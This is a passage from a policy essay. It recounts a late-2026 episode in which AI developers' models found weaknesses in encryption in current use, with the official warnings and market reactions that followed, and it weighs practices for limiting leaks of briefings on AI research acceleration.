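Weeks before December, and before people online began to claim that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the account in *The New York Times*, whose sources said the agency also wanted to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied.

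The NSA was an awkward agency to tell, because it both breaks and protects codes. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them for its own use. Only people with access to classified files could answer that. Either way, a company that reports a discovery to a government has to consider whether some part of that government would rather exploit it than warn anyone. The same risk arises when a foreign ministry learns how an AI developer speeds up its research.

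### The rumours, October to 30 November

The first rumours arose without a leak. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page that tracked the claims, traces them to speculation in October about AI's results in mathematics, followed by anonymous posts in November. People reasoned that if AI could settle famous open problems, it might also be able to break codes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted that developers were withholding results of this kind. Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi (2026) in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from readers who misunderstood Aaronson.

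On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he trusted rumours he had heard, but admitted that he hadn't seen the work. Two days later he added that the breakthrough he knew something specific about posed no imminent danger to any encryption in use. Somebody had evidently talked to him, but it may have been about research that Anthropic was about to publish anyway.

That research was also under embargo. Anthropic had shown it to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers. Over the weekend of 28 and 29 November, an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to a page on the panel's website about a still unpublished statement. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the page gave no result but confirmed that serious people were preparing to discuss one. Elon Musk wrote that he too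 was hearing that a laboratory might have cracked RSA.

On Monday 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was reviewing claims that somebody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA encryption. The agency was probably trying to reassure people, but in Tangermann's headline the announcement became a warning that RSA "may have been cracked". Germany may not have received the briefing that Britain did, or it may have known of a different weakness and checked this claim anyway. In either case, officials who investigate a false rumour in public make it more believable.

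Anthropic released four papers later that day. One described an improved quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three supported the security of lattice methods. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the new attack would still take far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Outside cryptographers agreed that it did not threaten anything in use. For about two days the release seemed to explain the rumours, and anyone who knew about the other finding could have let the public keep believing that.

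### The American statements of 2 December

On Wednesday 2 December the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) carried the notice by 1 p.m. in New York. The agency wrote that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. It called this danger, together with the one from quantum computers, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

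In a second statement that day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, said the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements can be consistent, since a weakness may be serious without being urgent. But one of these agencies had signed both, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them.

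The statements confirmed that more than one company had made discoveries affecting systems in use. They gave no algorithm, method or date, and did not make clear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers from two days earlier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the statements to those papers, while some cryptographers guessed the same day that officials knew of something else. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributed to the NSA a claim it had not made.

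The agency's practical guidance may have revealed more than its statements. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to find and remove several methods that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It did not tell them to remove the lattice standards, and it accepted larger versions of some older methods as a stopgap, including RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, compared the listed methods and inferred that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves.

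He may be wrong. The NSA did not say that anyone had weakened the listed methods, and it does not currently approve any of them for these networks, so the list might have been much the same without a discovery. But useful instructions have to include what people should replace, and readers can infer from that what may be weak. A government that told allies to protect particular research teams or types of data against a danger from AI acceleration would be giving similar clues.

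Late that night, eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the guidance in near-identical messages. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, went further, writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," according to Gulf Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026). He said he couldn't give all the details yet, but advised people to assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves.

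Prince confirmed that Cloudflare was among those briefed and gave a far more specific hint than the agencies had. He might have had permission, or he might have been giving cautious engineering advice that didn't depend on the briefing. Readers couldn't tell which, and because he had said he knew something, they had reason to treat even his guesses as information.

### Britain's added detail on 3 December

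Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its own advice on 2 December, which suggests it had some notice. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on Thursday that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

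Whitehouse settled the main question that the American statements had left open. He also said that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, which made the briefing public about a day after the warning and before the companies had explained anything. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, so he seems to have limited what he would disclose, and the Americans may have approved his full statement. There is no sign that Britain leaked anything before 2 December.

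Whitehouse had good reasons to say this much, since people who confused the two findings might have abandoned the post-quantum standards just when officials wanted them to adopt them faster. He added that criminals were unlikely to be able to use the discovery, that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that the public should not worry about bank accounts. An ally that receives a secret also has to answer its own public's questions, and may have to do so before the sender does.

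Late that day, NIST said in a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the older ones, but it too did not name the affected algorithms. Meanwhile, the security expert Bruce Schneier updated a post to say that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, a common elliptic curve. He warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people. If the source was right, the target of the discovery, its best-protected detail, stayed secret for months but leaked about a day after the government confirmed that there was a discovery. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thought that people were reading too much into the warnings.

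Academic cryptographers who knew more stayed largely silent. Soghoian believes they had promised secrecy and feared losing access to the most important development of their careers. Access can be withdrawn without a court or proof, and the threat of losing it might deter scientists more than ministers, who can usually get the information another way.

### The companies' statement of 5 December

By the weekend, the government and the companies had decided to coordinate. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI around midday on Saturday that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, were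 unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. A competitor could have used a date to infer which generation of model had been good enough. The companies did reveal that two laboratories had succeeded independently. From this, a Chinese developer could conclude that the result didn't depend on one lucky idea and that a strong enough model might find it again. Under the espionage model described earlier, this makes the prize more certain and also makes a rival more willing to look for it without stealing anything.

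The companies did not announce a pause. They pointed out that American laboratories were not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. The next day, Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA was considering tighter restrictions.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe Saturday's effort as an attempt to avoid repeating the previous days' confusion. The White House circulated the companies' statement along with one from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and an unnamed official told Axios that nobody needed to hoard food. VandeHei adds that the NSA had issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which may help explain why the agencies, the companies and the British spent three days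 clarifying it. The public still did not know whether the finding only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke a standard completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

### How Bitcoin moved

Bitcoin is an unusually direct way to bet on this news. Its owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and nobody can order an upgrade, so its users would have to agree on one. The table gives prices in dollars and times in New York time.

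| When | Bitcoin price | Latest news |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November, 8 a.m. | 59,166 | Rumours about RSA |
| 1 December, peak | 61,243 | Anthropic's lattice papers, the day before |
| 1 December, close | about 59,600 | No official warning yet |
| 2 December | above 59,000 | NSA notice, public by 1 p.m. |
| 3 December, low | about 51,000 | The companies' late-night endorsement |
| 3 December, late morning | about 54,300 | NSA warning and reactions to it |
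| 5 December, low before 6 a.m. | 43,303 | NIST statement and reports of a requested pause |
| 5 December, minutes after the joint statement | about 44,700 | Companies say no immediate threat |
| 5 December, mid-afternoon | about 43,200 | No further official detail |

The prices for 28 November, the peak and Saturday's low come from *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Rupture Brief gives Tuesday's close and Saturday's later prices. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* gives the prices for Wednesday and for Thursday's low.

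Neither the rumours of the last weekend in November nor Anthropic's papers moved Bitcoin's price much, although both were about breaking encryption. The first large fall, of about 14%, came overnight after the NSA's warning, which contained less information than the rumours but came from an official source. Euronews' *Bitcoin plunges to two-year low after NSA warns AI discoveries threaten cryptography* (2026) had reported the fall by 6:38 a.m. New York time on Thursday.

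Still, the trigger is uncertain. Bitcoin was trading above $59,000 on Wednesday, the day the NSA notice appeared, and the companies' messages and Prince's posts came before Thursday's low. Reuters attributed the fall to the companies' warning. Investors could have been reacting to the government, to a briefed executive telling them not to underestimate the problem, or to each other. Whitehouse spoke some time on Thursday, and the fall was well under way by late morning in London, so his extra detail probably did not cause it.

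Investors had other reasons to sell bitcoin. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) quotes analysts who cited an already weak appetite for risk and growing expectations of higher interest rates. Bitcoin had lost more than half its value since its October 2025 record. Nvidia's chief executive was also facing senators' questions over chip smuggling that day, and fighting between the United States and Iran had escalated. But European shares ended little changed, and the Nasdaq recovered its early losses during the morning. A broad flight from risk would have hurt them too, so the encryption warning remains the best explanation for most of Thursday's fall.

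It explains the rest less well. About two-thirds of the drop between Tuesday's close and Saturday's low happened after Thursday's partial recovery. NIST's statement, Schneier's note about P-256, the news of the requested pause and American employment figures all came out in that time. Berkowitz reports that cryptocurrencies lost $200 billion in value in a day, in one of the largest liquidations on record. In a liquidation, exchanges sell the holdings of customers who borrowed to invest and can no longer cover their losses. Those sales lower the price further and force more sales. So an official warning can start a fall that grows for reasons unrelated to how bad the news is.

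Bitcoin rose about 3% within three minutes of Saturday's reassuring joint statement but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Investors had asked whether Bitcoin's own mathematics was safe, and the companies hadn't answered.

### Why cybersecurity shares rose

Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 13% in early trading on Thursday. The Standard's *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled* reports closing gains of 13.5% and 14%. Shares in quantum computer makers also rose, with IonQ up more than 15% early in the day. The wider market moved little that morning, so almost all of these early gains were abnormal returns in the sense used for earlier AI news.

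In March, shares in the same two security companies had each fallen about 6% when a leak revealed how good Claude Mythos was at hacking. Both stories were about AI becoming better at defeating computer security. The shares may have reacted differently because in December the government told every organisation to replace its encryption, which sounded like years of paid work, while in March investors saw a model that might compete with the security companies. The government's response to the encryption discovery seems to have mattered more to these shares than the discovery itself. An official who had learned of the finding in the summer and remembered only that AI progress hurts security shares would have bet the wrong way.

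People who knew the timing had a better opportunity. Someone who bet against Bitcoin at Tuesday's close and took the profit at Thursday's low would have made about 14%. Quite a few people could have known by then or soon after, because officials had to write two statements and a technical guide, and staff at several companies had to approve the endorsement. Musk said he had missed a request to add SpaceX to it. Because publication was so near, this case resembles the British statistics more than a briefing with no end date.

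No published evidence shows that anyone made such a trade. Bitcoin fell almost 3% between its peak on 1 December and that day's close, which is consistent with a leak, but it often moves that much without any news. Bitcoin traders can also use exchanges outside the United States, which would make their trades harder to investigate than trades in shares.

### How well the secret held

The affected algorithms and the method apparently stayed out of public view from the first reports until at least 2 December. This is only modest evidence that the companies and agencies were very discreet. If 200 people knew for four months (both figures are invented), they would have had about a 45% chance of keeping the secret at the earlier assumed leak rate of 0.1% a month, and about a 92% chance at a tenth of that rate. Their success favours the lower rate by only about two to one. As with the older secrets,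 the evidence also covers only leaks that became public, not the Chinese theft that American officials feared.

The secret may also have lasted because it was hard to pass on. A mathematical weakness takes some effort to explain, and a reporter would need an expert to check it. In that respect, the encryption finding is a better guide to how long a developer's methods might stay secret than to how long its pace of progress would, since that can be stated in a few words.

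### Where encryption differs from acceleration

Officials who warned about encryption could tell people to adopt the post-quantum standards, which already existed, so a statement could omit the frightening details and still be useful. Governments have no comparable instruction to give about AI acceleration. A vague public warning would leave people to imagine both the danger and the remedy, roughly as Bitcoin's owners had to.

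Investors would also find it harder to decide what to sell. Bitcoin was the obvious choice after the encryption warning, but acceleration could raise or lower the price of almost any technology share. Much about the acceleration was also already public by December. A similar official statement might therefore cause a smaller fall, or one spread over more companies. It could cause a larger fall if investors took it to mean that the true speed was far above METR's estimate.

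Finally, a mathematical discovery is either valid or not. American officials could show the British a result that British mathematicians were able to check, and Whitehouse could then vouch for it in a sentence. Foreign experts cannot check the speed of a company's research that way. An ally would need months of internal data or would have to take the company's word, so an official in Whitehouse's position could tell journalists much less.

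## Practices that limit who knows, and what they cost

The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret and the time they have to keep it, so a sender can reduce the risk by telling fewer people or shortening that time. Intelligence agencies have mostly limited the number of people. Financial regulators accept that some people must learn things early, and restrict what they may do before publication. A briefing on AI acceleration would need both kinds of rule, because both spies and traders would want its contents.

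### Choosing the readers

An American official needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" before seeing classified information, according to The IT Law Wiki. Need-to-know means that the official's duties require the information, so rank and clearance are not enough. A pamphlet for cleared staff, which The Black Vault reproduces, makes whoever holds the information responsible for checking all this before sharing it. This does little to prevent leaks to the press, because the holder is often the person who wants to talk. A foreign secretary who wants an adviser's opinion can also easily decide that the adviser needs to know.

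Under a named access list, the two governments agree before the briefing on who will be told, and the recipient has to ask before adding anyone. This limits the number of people who could leak or trade, and investigators know whom to question. The planners of D-Day kept such a list, called BIGOT, of people who knew where and when the Allies would land. In April 1944 German torpedo boats sank landing ships during a rehearsal off the English coast, and ten officers on the list went missing. Commanders knew from the list whose capture would endanger the invasion and, by the usual account, searched until they had found all ten bodies.

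A list of who may read a file limits access only if the computer's permissions match it and it includes the administrators. Teixeira could read secrets because he maintained the network.

The United States can protect its most sensitive material with special access programmes. *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the White House order that governs American classification, lets a few senior officials create one when the threat to specific information is exceptional and ordinary rules would not protect it. They should normally keep the number of people with access small. Such a programme would suit the method behind acceleration. The government keeps the existence of some programmes secret, which also guards against unintended confirmation.

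The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. A developer's training method does not become classified just because it would be dangerous if it leaked, so the security of the original copy would still depend on the company. The order also does not bind foreign officials. The US government relies instead on agreements in which allies promise to protect American secrets roughly as well as it does, and it has no such agreement with China.

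### Markings and tear lines

Originator control lets the supplier of information veto its further release, and markings on the page put that veto into practice. Under *Classification and Control Markings System* (2009), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, NOFORN means that no foreigner may see the text without the originator's permission. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, allows release only to those countries.

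Officials mark each portion of a document, and the whole document takes the most protective marking in it. One sentence marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) about how Anthropic trains its models would therefore keep an otherwise shareable ten-page paper from the British. The briefer would do better to write separate papers on the speed of AI progress and on training methods from the start.

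A tear line is a version of a report that more people may see. The name comes from a line on the page. A reader could tear off the text below it and pass it on. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, describes a tear line as the substance of a report without the sources, methods or operational details. An intelligence agency can ask the agency that produced a report for a tear line and suggest the wording, but the originating agency has to approve it. The originating agency has 24 hours to answer an urgent request and normally a week for a routine one. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the other agency can appeal.

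Threat reports under originator control must include a tear line. Finished assessments that combine many sources are exempt, and a paper on acceleration would probably be one. Someone would therefore have to request a tear line well before the meeting, or the minister might receive either the full paper or nothing.

The directive also requires a tear line to be consistent with the original, but this is a low standard that Anthropic's vague public statement in August would have met. A useful tear line on speed would give the range and the date of the measurement.

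Markings make an accidental leak less likely and leave an official with less excuse for a deliberate one, but they would not stop a spy such as Klaus Fuchs, who had no intention of obeying them.

### Reading rooms, spoken briefings and marked copies

American rules forbid people to take classified information off an agency's premises without permission. The same restriction can protect a document abroad. The British experts read the paper at the American embassy, leave their phones outside and hand the paper back, so no copy reaches a British network for someone to steal. But they can't run calculations on it, compare it with their own data or reread it when they think of an objection the next day.

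A spoken briefing leaves even less written material behind. It suits the fact and speed of acceleration, which fit in a sentence, but is poorly suited to explaining the method. Listeners can also misremember what they heard. A minister who was told that models are "improving twice as fast" may tell the cabinet that they are twice as good. Ministers also make their own notes, which carry none of the sender's markings, so it is safer for both sides to agree on a short written record.

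Individually marked copies are mainly a defence against leaks to the press. If a paper has five places where either of two phrases would do, the sender can make 2⁵, or 32, versions, enough to give each of 25 foreign readers a unique one. If a newspaper prints all five phrases, the sender knows whose copy was leaked. If it prints only one, the sender can rule out about half the readers. If it reports only that progress has doubled, the sender can't rule out anyone.

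Leakers know that individual copies of a document can be made identifiable. In 2016, members of the German parliament could read drafts of a planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States only in a guarded room, without their phones. That May, Greenpeace published 248 pages of the drafts. It retyped them first because the documents had been treated to make individual copies identifiable. Nobody has publicly established who supplied them.

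A sender could give each government a different figure, such as 1.9 for London and 2.1 for Paris, so that even a paraphrased leak would reveal which government it came from. But the two governments would probably compare figures and stop trusting the briefing.

### Rules from finance

Financial rules mostly address trading, which secrecy rules tend to ignore. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to keep a list of who has inside information, why they have it, and when they got it. The people on the list acknowledge their duties in writing. A foreign ministry could keep the same kind of list, which investigators could compare with brokerage accounts. But a spy who obtained the list would know whom to approach, so the ministry should guard it as carefully as the briefing.

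Banks use a procedure called wall-crossing before they tell an investor about an unannounced deal. The bank first asks whether the investor is willing to receive inside information, and explains that an investor who accepts must not trade on it or pass it on. The bank describes the deal only after the investor agrees. It keeps a record of the conversation and tells the investor when the information is no longer sensitive.

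A briefer could do the same with a foreign official, and get explicit promises to keep quiet and not to trade. The request would have to be vague, since asking "Will you accept a ban on trading AI shares?" would reveal the subject before the official had agreed to anything. The official might also refuse. A finance minister who has to advise the cabinet on borrowing can hardly promise not to use what they learn about interest rates from the briefing.

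A trading ban can also leak information. If a ministry forbids twelve people to trade Nvidia or Anthropic, they learn which shares the news might move, and their brokers learn that something is happening. A permanent ban avoids this. In 2022 the US Federal Reserve barred its senior officials from buying individual shares or holding cryptocurrencies, and made them give 45 days' notice of most trades. Officials who work on AI could accept similar limits when they take the job, including limits on prediction markets and their spouses' accounts. A permanent ban also suits a secret with no publication date, because a temporary ban could stop people from selling their shares for years without their knowing when it would end.

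The last financial practice is to publish while markets are closed, so that investors can read the news before they trade on it. The NSA published its warning during trading hours on Wednesday 2 December. The companies released their joint statement on a Saturday, when stock exchanges were closed but Bitcoin was still trading. A government announcing acceleration on a Friday evening would give stock investors until Sunday evening, when American index futures reopen. That might reduce trading on misunderstood headlines, but it wouldn't stop an insider from buying on Friday afternoon. Only briefing fewer people, or briefing them closer to the announcement, does much to prevent that, as Britain found when it ended officials' early access to statistics.

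### What each person needs to hear

A sender can keep a lot secret by telling each recipient only what they need for their work. An official who prepares hospitals for cyberattacks needs a deadline and a list of precautions, and can do the job without knowing which developer is accelerating or why.

| Content | What a briefer could say | Who needs it | Suitable practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | AI is speeding up the research that produces new models | Any official; much of the public already knows | Public statement |
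| Speed | About twice the earlier pace, possibly 1.3 or 3 times, as of October | Head of government, finance ministry, national AI institute | Tear line for named countries, trading ban |
| Consequences | Finish urgent security work in one year instead of two | Hospitals, power companies, network operators | Instructions without the evidence |
| Method | Usually nothing | Two or three experts, if an ally has to check the claim | Supervised reading |
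| Date of an announcement | The day and hour | People preparing their own statements | Spoken notice the day before, trading ban |

The date may be the easiest detail to trade on, though it looks administrative, because knowing it removes most of the risk of waiting.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division between countries, with a small coalition for AI defence, a larger group of states that produce or supply the technology, and a still larger international community. It also suggests that governments prepare a "playbook" of options for the approach of recursive self-improvement. The playbook should specify which countries would be told what, since officials who have just had alarming news will be tempted to call everyone or no one.

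In their paper, they expect public bodies such as the British and American AI institutes to work inside developers while protecting the companies' intellectual property. That offers another way to protect the method. A few British experts could examine the evidence at the developer's offices and tell their minister whether it supports the claim, so no details of the method would need to reach the ministry.

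### The leak example with shorter lists

The earlier example had 60 people in Washington and at the developer, and 40 in each of five foreign governments. Suppose the sender cuts each foreign list to five people, and the assumed leak rate stays at 0.1% per person per month.

| Who knows | Leak within three months | Leak within one week |
|---|---|---|
| 60 at home, 200 abroad | 54% | 6% |
| 60 at home, 25 abroad | 23% | 2% |
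| 30 at home, 25 abroad | 15% | 1.3% |

If each foreign government briefs five people, 85 people know the secret for three months, a total of 255 person-months, and 60 of them work for the sender. Removing two more people from every foreign list would lower the three-month risk of a leak only from 23% to 20%, while halving the sender's own list would lower it to 15%. A sender that has already restricted its allies' lists can therefore reduce the risk more by shortening its own.

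The reduction depends on the five telling no one else. If each confides in one aide, the risk over three months is 28%. It also depends on who the five are. A list of five will probably consist of ministers and their closest advisers, and Pozen's evidence suggests that most leaks come from near the top. Suppose these people leak at ten times the assumed rate and everyone else leaks at the assumed rate. Cutting the lists from 40 to five then lowers the risk only from 77% to 61%, because the people most likely to leak are still on them.

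Keeping documents out of foreign offices separately reduces the risk of a leak. If each of the six governments holds the secret on a network with a 1% monthly chance of a breach, the risk when 85 people know is about 35%. If the five recipient governments hear the briefing or read it in an American embassy, and keep no files, the risk falls to 25%.

### Experts, errors and delay

A five-person briefing list can easily fill with a foreign minister, a private secretary, the prime minister's chief adviser, a finance official and the head of an intelligence agency, leaving no one who can judge whether a benchmark result means what the briefer thinks it does.

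Access rules can exclude even a government's own specialists. In June, Defense One (2026) relayed an official's account that NSA red teams, which attack systems to find security flaws, could no longer use Anthropic's Mythos model. Their authority to use it had come from Anthropic's early-access programme, which by then had grown to about 150 selected organisations in more than 15 countries. If the account is correct, a foreign water company might have been able to test the model when the NSA's red teams could not.

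When few experts can check a claim, mistakes survive longer. Before the Iraq war, American intelligence relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for its claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He had made the story up, but German intelligence controlled the source and would not let the Americans question him directly. Estimates of AI acceleration depend on choices such as whose models to include. Outsiders can argue about METR's choice because METR published it, but a minister briefed in secret might hear only "about double" and not the choices behind that figure.

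The 9/11 Commission Report, published in 2004, gives the best-known account of what happens when agencies hold information too tightly. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a visa to enter the United States. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001. The FBI then had less than three weeks to find them before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

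The Commission objected to need-to-know because the rule assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need the information. It also found that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but gained little by sharing. It recommended that agencies first write each report in its most shareable form, with the sources separated out, the principle behind a tear line. Congress passed an intelligence reform law later that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the tear line directive (FAS, 2012). The Reducing Over-Classification Act followed in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

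The lesson applies only partly to acceleration. Before the attacks, many offices held small clues that meant little separately, so nobody could have drawn up the right access list. The speed of one developer's research is a single finding, and the people who hold it already know it is important. But the knowledge needed to foresee its consequences is scattered, as the clues were. Someone who knows that models will soon find software flaws much faster probably does not know that a regional hospital still runs an unsupported operating system, and an access list of five people would probably include neither the hospital nor its regulator.

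Wider sharing also did harm, as the Teixeira leaks showed. A reasonable answer to both failures is to tell many people the consequences and show only a few the evidence, though somebody has to write a separate version without the evidence.

### Who checks the people who know

The White House order on classification opens with the principle that Americans should know what their government is doing, then presents secrecy as a necessary limit on that principle. Access lists make this secrecy hard to check, because outsiders can't object to decisions they don't know about.

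This seems to be happening in AI already. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thinks it looks like sensible, proactive governance. It may be, but a developer whose model the government blocked for a bad reason would find it hard to say so, and nobody else could compare its case with a rival's.

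A presidential order told agencies to test the cyber abilities of advanced models in a classified process, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers. That argument is stronger for the tests' general methods than for a list of attacks that worked.

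The usual compromise is a confidential briefing to a parliamentary committee, which is what Byrne asked Anthropic for. It means more people know, many of them politicians. In the 85-person example, adding eleven committee members who know the secret for three months would raise the risk of a leak from 23% to 25%. That increase is small compared with the benefit of letting somebody outside the executive ask why the government believes the figure.

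### The NSA's proposed research rules

The encryption discoveries led the NSA to consider much tighter limits. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the agency had sent AI companies proposed rules. People in the industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography research. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

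Clearances address espionage and careless staff, but they would also exclude many of the people who understand the subject, because the United States rarely clears foreigners. The companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for Americans. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own research. The loss of expertise would be considerable in cryptography, since Europeans did much of the work on ML-KEM, one of the standards the NSA wants everyone to move to.

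Learning of a weakness first would let officials prepare a warning before the news spread, but it would also give a code-breaking agency time to use the weakness. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots," Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters, in remarks Wheatley also reports.

The companies were already losing research time. Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and Anthropic had held back since October. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and pointed to estimates that Chinese models were about 90 days behind American ones. The pause covered only cryptography, so it did not shorten the overall American lead by two months. Anthropic could keep improving its models in general, and a better model might recover some of the lost time.

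Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government had correctly decided that it gets to determine "who sees what when" in this area. He also called encryption a special case, which matters if officials want to extend the rules to acceleration. A small team can do sensitive cryptography, but most of a developer's technical staff spend their time on research that makes AI research faster. A clearance requirement would therefore cover nearly the whole company and could stop its work for months while the government checked everyone.

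### Keep it secret or plan to publish

The case for tight secrecy is strongest for the method behind the acceleration. A rival's copying of the method cannot be undone, and every month it is delayed gives governments longer to prepare. Secrecy can also avoid frightening a rival into a crash programme.

Soghoian thinks secrecy would fail in cryptography because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the argument more carefully. Goldwasser writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Slowing legitimate research would therefore leave adversaries free to find the same things. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations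 of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

She supports coordination with security agencies and does not want researchers to publish every weakness at once. She thinks careful disclosure is essential when people need time to fix systems. But she objects to slowing the discoveries themselves, because people trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it.

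The value of secrecy depends on how soon someone else would find the same thing. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance each month of discovering a developer's method independently. Even without leaks or theft, the chance that the method is still exclusive after six months is about 53%. If theft adds a separate 5% chance each month, that falls to 39%. On these invented figures, secrecy gives the developer several useful months but is too unreliable for a plan that needs two years.

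Goldwasser's argument is somewhat weaker for AI acceleration than for cryptography. A mathematician may need little more than a good idea, but a laboratory that discovers how to automate research still needs enough chips to do it. Testing also makes encryption safer because users can replace whatever fails, whereas having more people accelerate AI research would not by itself make anyone better able to control the results. Her point about borders still applies to the speed of AI progress, because Chinese developers can evaluate American models when they are released and see how quickly they are improving.

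Publication has benefits that secrecy can't provide. Once everybody has a figure, it is worthless to an insider trader, and experts can correct it. The 9/11 Commission gives an example of how publicity might also prevent harm. In August 2001, the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member taking flying lessons. A captured plotter said that the plot's leaders might have cancelled the attacks if they had learned of the arrest. His guess is weak evidence, but the officials who kept the arrest quiet could not consider that possibility because they did not know how significant the arrest was.

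Planned publication looks like the better choice for the speed of acceleration, because that figure is unlikely to stay secret for long. A sender can still try to protect the method, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report, though the figure and the method are hard to separate completely.

A publication date also lets the sender consult more people. Two hundred foreign officials who know for one day create no more risk than 25 who know for eight days, and at the assumed rate they add less than one percentage point to the chance of a leak. The sender could include engineers and planners it would have to leave out if the secret had to last three months. They would have only a day to find mistakes, so the sender might have a few experts check the estimate earlier and tell everyone else just before publication.

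### What a prepared statement can do

Even with a plan, someone may leak how fast AI is accelerating first. Unprepared officials will then write their statements separately and in a hurry, and may cause the kind of confusion that followed the first encryption warnings, as Caputo and colleagues describe.

The later joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI is a fair model of what to include. The companies confirmed the finding, identified what was unaffected, endorsed a specific action and set themselves a deadline for it. They also announced what they would not reveal, so reporters at least knew that the silence was deliberate. A statement on acceleration could give the estimated speed with its range and date, explain that people still direct the research, and promise a new measurement by a certain month. The sender and its allies should agree on the text beforehand, so that a British official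 questioned in the early morning does not add a detail before officials in Washington are awake.

Advising the public is harder because acceleration has no equivalent of the post-quantum standards. The best available advice is probably the ordinary guidance the Five Eyes agencies gave in June, such as patching faster, though it may sound inadequate compared with the news.

A public statement can't undo what a spy has learned or cancel trades that an insider has already made. It may not calm prices either, as Bitcoin's brief rise after the joint statement suggests. If officials can't safely answer the question investors care about most, a reassuring statement mostly draws attention to the missing answer. Readers who doubt the sender will also want evidence, but the sender is often trying to keep the most convincing evidence secret.

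The draft can also leak, as the Mythos leak showed, so it needs the same access list as the briefing. Its writers can leave the figures blank until they need them.

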